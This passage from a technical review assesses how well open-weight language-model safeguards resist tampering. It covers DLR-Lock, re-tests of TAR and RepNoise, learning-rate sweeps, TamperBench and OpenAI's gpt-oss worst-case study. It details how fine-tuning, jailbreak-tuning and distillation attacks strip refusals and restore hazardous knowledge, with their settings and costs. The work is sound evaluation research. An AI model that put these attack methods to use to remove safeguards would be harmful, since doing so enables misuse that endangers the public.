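| Wikipedia text | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 40 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| BeaverTails (harmful answers) | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 28 |
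| Computer code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 26.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 14.7 |

Each number is the locked model's requirement divided by the original model's. The token columns compare the tokens each model needs to reach the same loss, except for SST-2, where they compare the steps needed to reach 90% accuracy. The times for Alpaca and BeaverTails compare how long each model takes to reach its own lowest loss.

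Because the definition requires the same K for every task, the row with the weakest result limits K. On SST-2 the locked models needed about as many steps as the originals, so the only remaining obstacles are the factor of 4/3 in arithmetic and any slowdown the attacker's software cannot remove. The BeaverTails row is not a direct measure of safety because it records how well a model predicts unsafe answers, not whether it writes them. The models in that row had also never learned to refuse, so the experiment does not show how long refusals would survive fine-tuning.

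The depth of the chains doesn't explain the extra tokens. Sakamoto and colleagues locked their 1.7-billion-parameter model with chains of 142, 71, 35, 17, 8, 4 and 2 layers, and with a single layer. All eight versions levelled off at about the same loss, clearly above the original's. They attribute this to the mismatch between the new blocks and the ones they replaced, but they observed it only in these runs and can't bound it. Deeper chains do make every step slower, for the attacker and for everyone else.

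### Attackers who know about the lock

Sakamoto and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training small LoRA add-ons in the attention blocks was faster than full fine-tuning but ended at a higher loss, 2.64 compared with 2.50, while the unlocked model reached 2.34. The backward calculation must still pass through every chain, and the LoRA attack ran out of memory without recomputation. Keeping the learning rate constant instead of lowering it over time barely changed the gap between the locked and unlocked models, and it made the locked model diverge at a learning rate that had previously been stable.

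The more serious attack reverses the lock by putting ordinary MLP blocks back and distilling them from the locked model, which only has to run forward and so slows the attacker very little. Of the runs that reached the lowest band of perplexity, the one with the fewest operations took 7.5 × 10¹⁸. Locking the model had taken 6.3 × 10¹⁸, and an ordinary fine-tuning run of 5,000 steps takes about a fiftieth as many. Perplexity was still falling when the runs ended, so a full recovery would take more. At the speed and H100 rate used earlier for the *Deep Ignorance* attack, the attacker's 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations would cost about $17. A real run would probably be less efficient, and the figure leaves out the cost of running the locked model to produce the targets.

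The attacker did better with the text the developer had used for locking, which a provider can keep private. With four times as much compute, recovery using that text reached a perplexity of 15.2, compared with 15.7 and 16.05 using two versions of a public web collection. Keeping the text private makes recovery less efficient but doesn't prevent it. Sakamoto and colleagues did not test an attacker who restores only some of the blocks, but they expect this attack's cost to fall between those of fine-tuning the locked model as it is and restoring every block, the two attacks they measured.

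### Harmless users and shared copies

DLR-Lock slows fine-tuning on any data, which Sakamoto and colleagues present as a strength because an attacker can't avoid the slowdown by choosing a different harmful dataset. They acknowledge that it slows harmless fine-tuning too, so the method fails the trainability condition for immunization. The locked model is also slower for people who never train it. With the special code, the locked 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 3.5 times as long as the original to process a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and 1.2 times as long for one of 32,768. A shorter chain reduces this delay but also makes each of the attacker's training steps faster.

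Recovery by distillation also sets an upper limit on K. If recovery takes compute R and fine-tuning the recovered model takes c, the locking factor for that task is at most (R + c)/c. If R equals 50 of the 5,000-step runs, the limit is 51 for one such run, which processed 41 million tokens, provided the attacker accepts the quality of the recovered model. For a job of 300 million tokens, the limit drops to about 8, so it is lowest for the attackers who need the most training.

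K also compares single adaptations, and Sakamoto and colleagues note that attackers can spread the cost of one recovery over many. If N adaptations share it, each costs

1 + R / (N × c)

times as much as adapting the original. With R = 50c, that is 6 times for 10 adaptations, 2 times for 50 and 1.05 times for 1,000. The first recovery may even come from a harmless user, since a company that fine-tunes a locked model often has its own reason to restore the original blocks.

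## What experiments can establish about cost

A locking factor, like any other measure of resistance, depends on the attacker's lowest-cost strategy, and an experimenter can try only some of the possible strategies. One successful attack proves that the cost is no higher than that attack's, but failed attacks, however many, prove nothing about untried ones. Failures can establish a lower limit on the cost only if the tester has tried every attack in the family, or if a proof connects the attacks they tried to the rest. Such a proof was possible for the one-weight model because lower learning rates were always slower, but nothing guarantees a similar order among a language model's learning rates.

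A published figure for resistance can only fall as more people test the model. "Resists 10,000 steps" means that the testers stopped at 10,000 steps without a successful attack. Such an attack may need 10,001 steps, or 50 steps at a setting they did not try.

### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested two published defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, mostly with attacks that the developers had already tried. TAR trains a model against simulated attacks, and RepNoise pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues cite a claim that TAR resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, although its developers, Tamirisa and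 colleagues, claim only "hundreds of steps" in their published abstract.

The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so the attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was about as harmful as the undefended model. They also ran three 1,000-step attacks on TAR five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on WMDP-Bio back to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The developers' figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they had reported their results honestly, but the attacker had been unlucky in the runs they did.

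An attack that succeeds in one run out of five takes five runs on average, or 5,000 steps at 1,000 steps per run. Averaging the loss over runs can hide the success. If four runs end with a loss of 0.5 and one ends at 0.005, the average is 0.401, so by a definition based on average loss the attack never reached its target, even though one run gave the attacker the model they wanted. Five failures in five runs are also weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, because the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 45%.

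When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training code with a widely used public library, keeping the same settings, the attacks became more consistent, and RepNoise did no better than the undefended model. Similarly, a small change to the learning rate schedule made an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed succeed reliably.

They also found that in the attacks TAR had resisted, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss jumped, which probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. The changed schedule mostly avoided the jump. Much of TAR's measured resistance may therefore have come from unstable early training, and an attacker can look for settings that avoid it. Diagnosing why an attack failed is more useful than running many more that fail, because the tester learns which attack to try next.

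Qi and colleagues raised an earlier TAR release's score on WMDP-Bio without any training. The model scored about 25% until they put the questions in the chat format that the underlying model normally uses and had people or GPT-4o pick out the answers from the full replies. Accuracy then rose above 45%, which corresponds to knowing more than a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. A later release fixed this weakness but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Before measuring how many steps an attack takes to restore knowledge, a tester therefore has to know how much the model still has.

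The re-tests also show that some attacks need no dangerous data, so its price does not limit them. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples largely restored RepNoise's tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning TAR on the text its developers had wanted it to retain largely restored its score on hazardous biology.

Qi and colleagues accept that these defences may raise an attacker's costs in some cases, but ask developers to state exactly which attacks a claim covers. They compare this to the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it is useful because it specifies the tools and the time. The comparison is too favourable to developers of open models, though, because a burglar has to work on the one safe in the building, while an attacker can make as many copies of a model as they like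 and needs to succeed on only one.

### Changing the learning rate

In the SpecDef paper, Rosati and colleagues applied relearning attacks to ten earlier defences. For most, they used the same five learning rates, three runs per rate and 60% target on WMDP-Bio as in their tests of SpecDef, and they stopped unsuccessful runs after 510 steps. The table gives average step counts for some of the models, and final scores where the runs reached 510 steps without success.

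| Model | Score before attack | Lowest rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | none (56%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | none (47%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | none (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Strong data filter | 41% | | | none (48%) | 126 |

A developer who tested TAR only at the lowest learning rate would have reported that 510 steps barely changed the score. At ten times that rate, the attack succeeded in 66 steps. Seven of the nine defences tested at the lowest rate survived all 510 steps, but attacks at the next rate up succeeded against every one of them. Even the undefended model took 93 steps to attack at the lowest rate, so that rate was a poor choice for the attacker.

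TAR still took at least three times as many steps to break as the undefended model at every rate, and more than six times as many at the highest. Part of the difference comes from the undefended model's head start of 19 points. Because the attacker picks the rate, the useful comparison is between the lowest step counts in each row, which are 66 for TAR and 10 for the undefended model. By that measure, the unlearning methods ELM and RMU about doubled the number of steps needed.

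The averages can mislead when some runs never succeed. GradDiff, a method not in the table, averaged 223 ± 248 steps at the second-lowest rate. Those numbers are consistent with two runs that succeeded at step 80 and one that was still failing at step 510. Counting the failed run as 510 steps treats it as a success at that step, and the resulting average describes none of the three runs. An attacker who ran all three in parallel and stopped at the first success would have used about 240 steps in total, and one whose first run succeeded would have used 80.

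The success threshold also affects the result. The undefended model scored 48% before any attack, but O'Brien and colleagues measured 65% for Llama 3.1 8B on the benchmark's robust set, so the sweep's scoring probably understates what the model knows. In that case, the first few steps of every attack may mostly teach the model how to take the test, and reaching a 60% threshold would reflect that as well as any recovered knowledge of biology.

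The strong filter is the hardest row to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues reported that it resisted 10,000 steps, but here an attack passed 60% in 126. Their unfiltered model reached only 53% on this benchmark, so a filtered model that scores above 60% has gained more than the filter removed. The two experiments measure different things, so the 126 steps do not refute the earlier result. The difference does show that a step count is hard to interpret unless the threshold and scoring method are reported with it.

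O'Brien and colleagues compared the size of their attack with those in ten earlier papers on language models with at least a billion parameters. Theirs was the largest in distinct examples, in steps, and in steps multiplied by batch size, which came to 160,000 training sequences, although they warn that such settings are difficult to compare. The sequence count ignores length, which was up to 2,048 tokens in their runs and may be a few dozen in a set of short questions and answers. More importantly, they ran the main attack at a single learning rate. Running 500 steps at each of 20 settings takes the same compute as running 10,000 steps at one setting, and is more likely to find a weakness that depends on the setting. The single long run is better at finding weaknesses that appear only with long training, so a test needs some of both.

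Even the lowest numbers in the table are only upper limits on the attacker's cost. Rosati and colleagues report that optimizers that estimate curvature undid the earlier defences very easily. They also report defeating those defences with their own method of rescaling weights.

### A search of the same size for every model

Two defences can't be ranked if different teams tested them with different attacks. The benchmark TamperBench is meant to solve this by applying the same search for training settings to every model. For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with an automatic tool that chose the settings, then reported the most harmful result within their limit of a 10% loss in general ability. With 21 models and nine attacks, that comes to about 7,500 trials.

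The strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with prompts designed to bypass refusals. It averaged 0.84 on the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale, and the five other malicious attacks on the weights averaged between 0.76 and 0.82. A developer who tested only ordinary fine-tuning would have slightly underestimated the worst case for most models.

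The ranking of models is less informative. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores all fell between 0.86 and 0.90. The highest of 40 noisy scores also tends to be slightly too high, which matters when models differ by a few hundredths. Safety-trained Qwen3 models were somewhat less harmful after the attack than versions without that training, while Llama models showed the opposite. Hossain and colleagues attribute the Llama result to better-written harmful answers, since the models refused about equally often. That difference reflects the models' ability and does not measure how much work the attack took.

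TAR had the best worst-case harmfulness score of the published defences, 0.12 below the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, the test used for general ability, against about 45% for the original. Roughly eight points of the loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Because the harmfulness scale gives higher scores to specific and convincing replies, some of TAR's apparent resistance may be due to this loss of ability.

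Hossain and colleagues also show that a defence tuned against a weak attack can seem to give nearly complete protection and still fail against a stronger one. They tuned the settings of two defences against an attack limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. One of the defences, Booster, cut the harmfulness of a Qwen3 model under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness reached 0.82 or higher with every version of both defences, tuned or not.

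TamperBench measures how harmful a model becomes after a search of fixed size. It does not rank models by the steps or compute that an attacker needs, and two models that both score 0.85 could differ tenfold in those amounts. It also covers only refusals. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that some safeguards built against fine-tuning also fail against attacks that need no training, so a step count can miss the easiest attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning alone is an incomplete test.

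### A developer's own worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it as hard as it could towards harm and measured the result, rather than trying to show that the model resisted fine-tuning (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The assumed attacker is technically skilled, can collect specialised data and has a large compute budget, for example a seven-figure sum in dollars. The attacker cannot train a comparable model from scratch, so the exercise falls below the cost ceiling.

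A further round of training that rewarded compliance easily brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving general ability. For biology, the researchers then trained the model on specialised data and in using a web browser. It improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused, but on most tests it scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold for biological risk. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

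Extra cybersecurity training hardly helped. The model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures were general, such as using time poorly and giving up too early. Scores on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks where attacks required a chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

This study asks what an attacker can achieve with a given budget, whereas a claim about resistance states what a given achievement costs. The two are readings of one curve:

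V(B) = the highest capability that any attack costing at most B can reach

C(v) = the lowest cost of any attack that reaches capability v

V(B) is at least v exactly when C(v) is at most B. To show that a release is safe, a developer needs an upper limit on V(B), or equivalently a lower limit on C(v), and experiments cannot supply one. Although their paper's title refers to the worst case, Wallace and colleagues found only a lower limit on V. The true worst case is at least as bad as their result and may be worse.

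The researchers acknowledge that they may have fallen short of what an attacker could achieve. Their training data was small and covered only some skills. They used simple tools, while others have had better results with systems that divide a task among several agents. They also did not try further pretraining on the dangerous text that OpenAI had filtered out. Another of their comparisons suggests this would bring no quick gains, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology-related pretraining data. This evidence is indirect, but few studies try to estimate what an attacker would gain from a method the testers did not try.

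An experiment at a single budget also gives little information about smaller ones. If $1 million of training brings a model close to o3, the cost of reaching that level is at most $1 million, and it might be $5,000. Scores recorded during the training run would help, because each one gives an upper limit on the cost of the capability the model had reached by then. Wallace and colleagues also estimate a cost of running the model, rather than training it. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to their results, they calculate that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional hacking exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws but would probably expose someone attacking a live system.

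Wallace and colleagues note that their comparison with other open models is biased. They fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from the rivals. This makes gpt-oss look like a larger addition to existing risk than it probably was, which is the safer direction for an error in a release decision. The absolute result for gpt-oss errs the other way, toward understating the risk, and will become less accurate because attackers keep the same weights while training methods and tools improve every year.

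Few developers have published even this much. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) finds no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weights models comprehensively test what their models can do with the safeguards removed.

### What a cost claim has to report

Another team can check a claim about cost only if it can repeat and extend the test, which requires at least seven pieces of information.

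The claim should define the attack family by stating which weights the attacker may train, with which optimizers, over what range of settings and on what kinds of data, including harmless data. It should separately list which of these attacks the developer ran. If the claim covers every optimizer but the developer tested only two, the tests support only a small part of it.

The number of steps an attacker needs depends on how much they have to search for good settings. In the learning-rate sweep, an attacker who already knew the best rate for TAR needed 66 steps. Running all five rates side by side would have taken about 330, and the full sweep, with three runs per rate, took about 2,500. Developers should also search as hard for the best attack on the undefended model as on the defended one, or the ratio between the two measurements will reflect the difference in search effort.

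The claim should give the outcome of the run for every random seed. A run that stopped at 510 without success should be recorded as "more than 510", not 510.

Papers that report a success threshold should also give the scoring method, the prompt format and the undefended model's score. Reporting several thresholds is better than reporting one, and reporting the whole curve of score against cost is better still, because readers can then apply their own threshold.

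Developers should also report which preliminary rewritings of the weights they tried, on the original model as well as the protected one, and how much compute these took.

The claim should also give the model's general ability after the attack and how much of that ability the testers allowed the attack to remove. Testers choose this limit, and when Hossain and colleagues raised theirs from 10% to 20%, the harmfulness scores rose further. A developer should therefore show the result at more than one limit.

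Total cost should cover compute, including failed runs and any rewriting, and data, counted in distinct tokens with an estimate of what it takes to collect them. Suppose a developer tries 80 settings with five seeds each, and the cheapest successful run uses 10¹⁹ operations and 20 million distinct tokens. At the speed and price used earlier for an H100, that run takes about five GPU-hours and costs $22. If all 400 runs were of similar length, repeating the whole search would cost about $9,000. The developer can say that breaking the safeguard costs at most $22 in compute for someone who knows the right setting and at most $9,000 for someone who has to find it by the same search, plus the price of the data in both cases. Both figures should be reported as upper bounds because another tester may break the safeguard for less.
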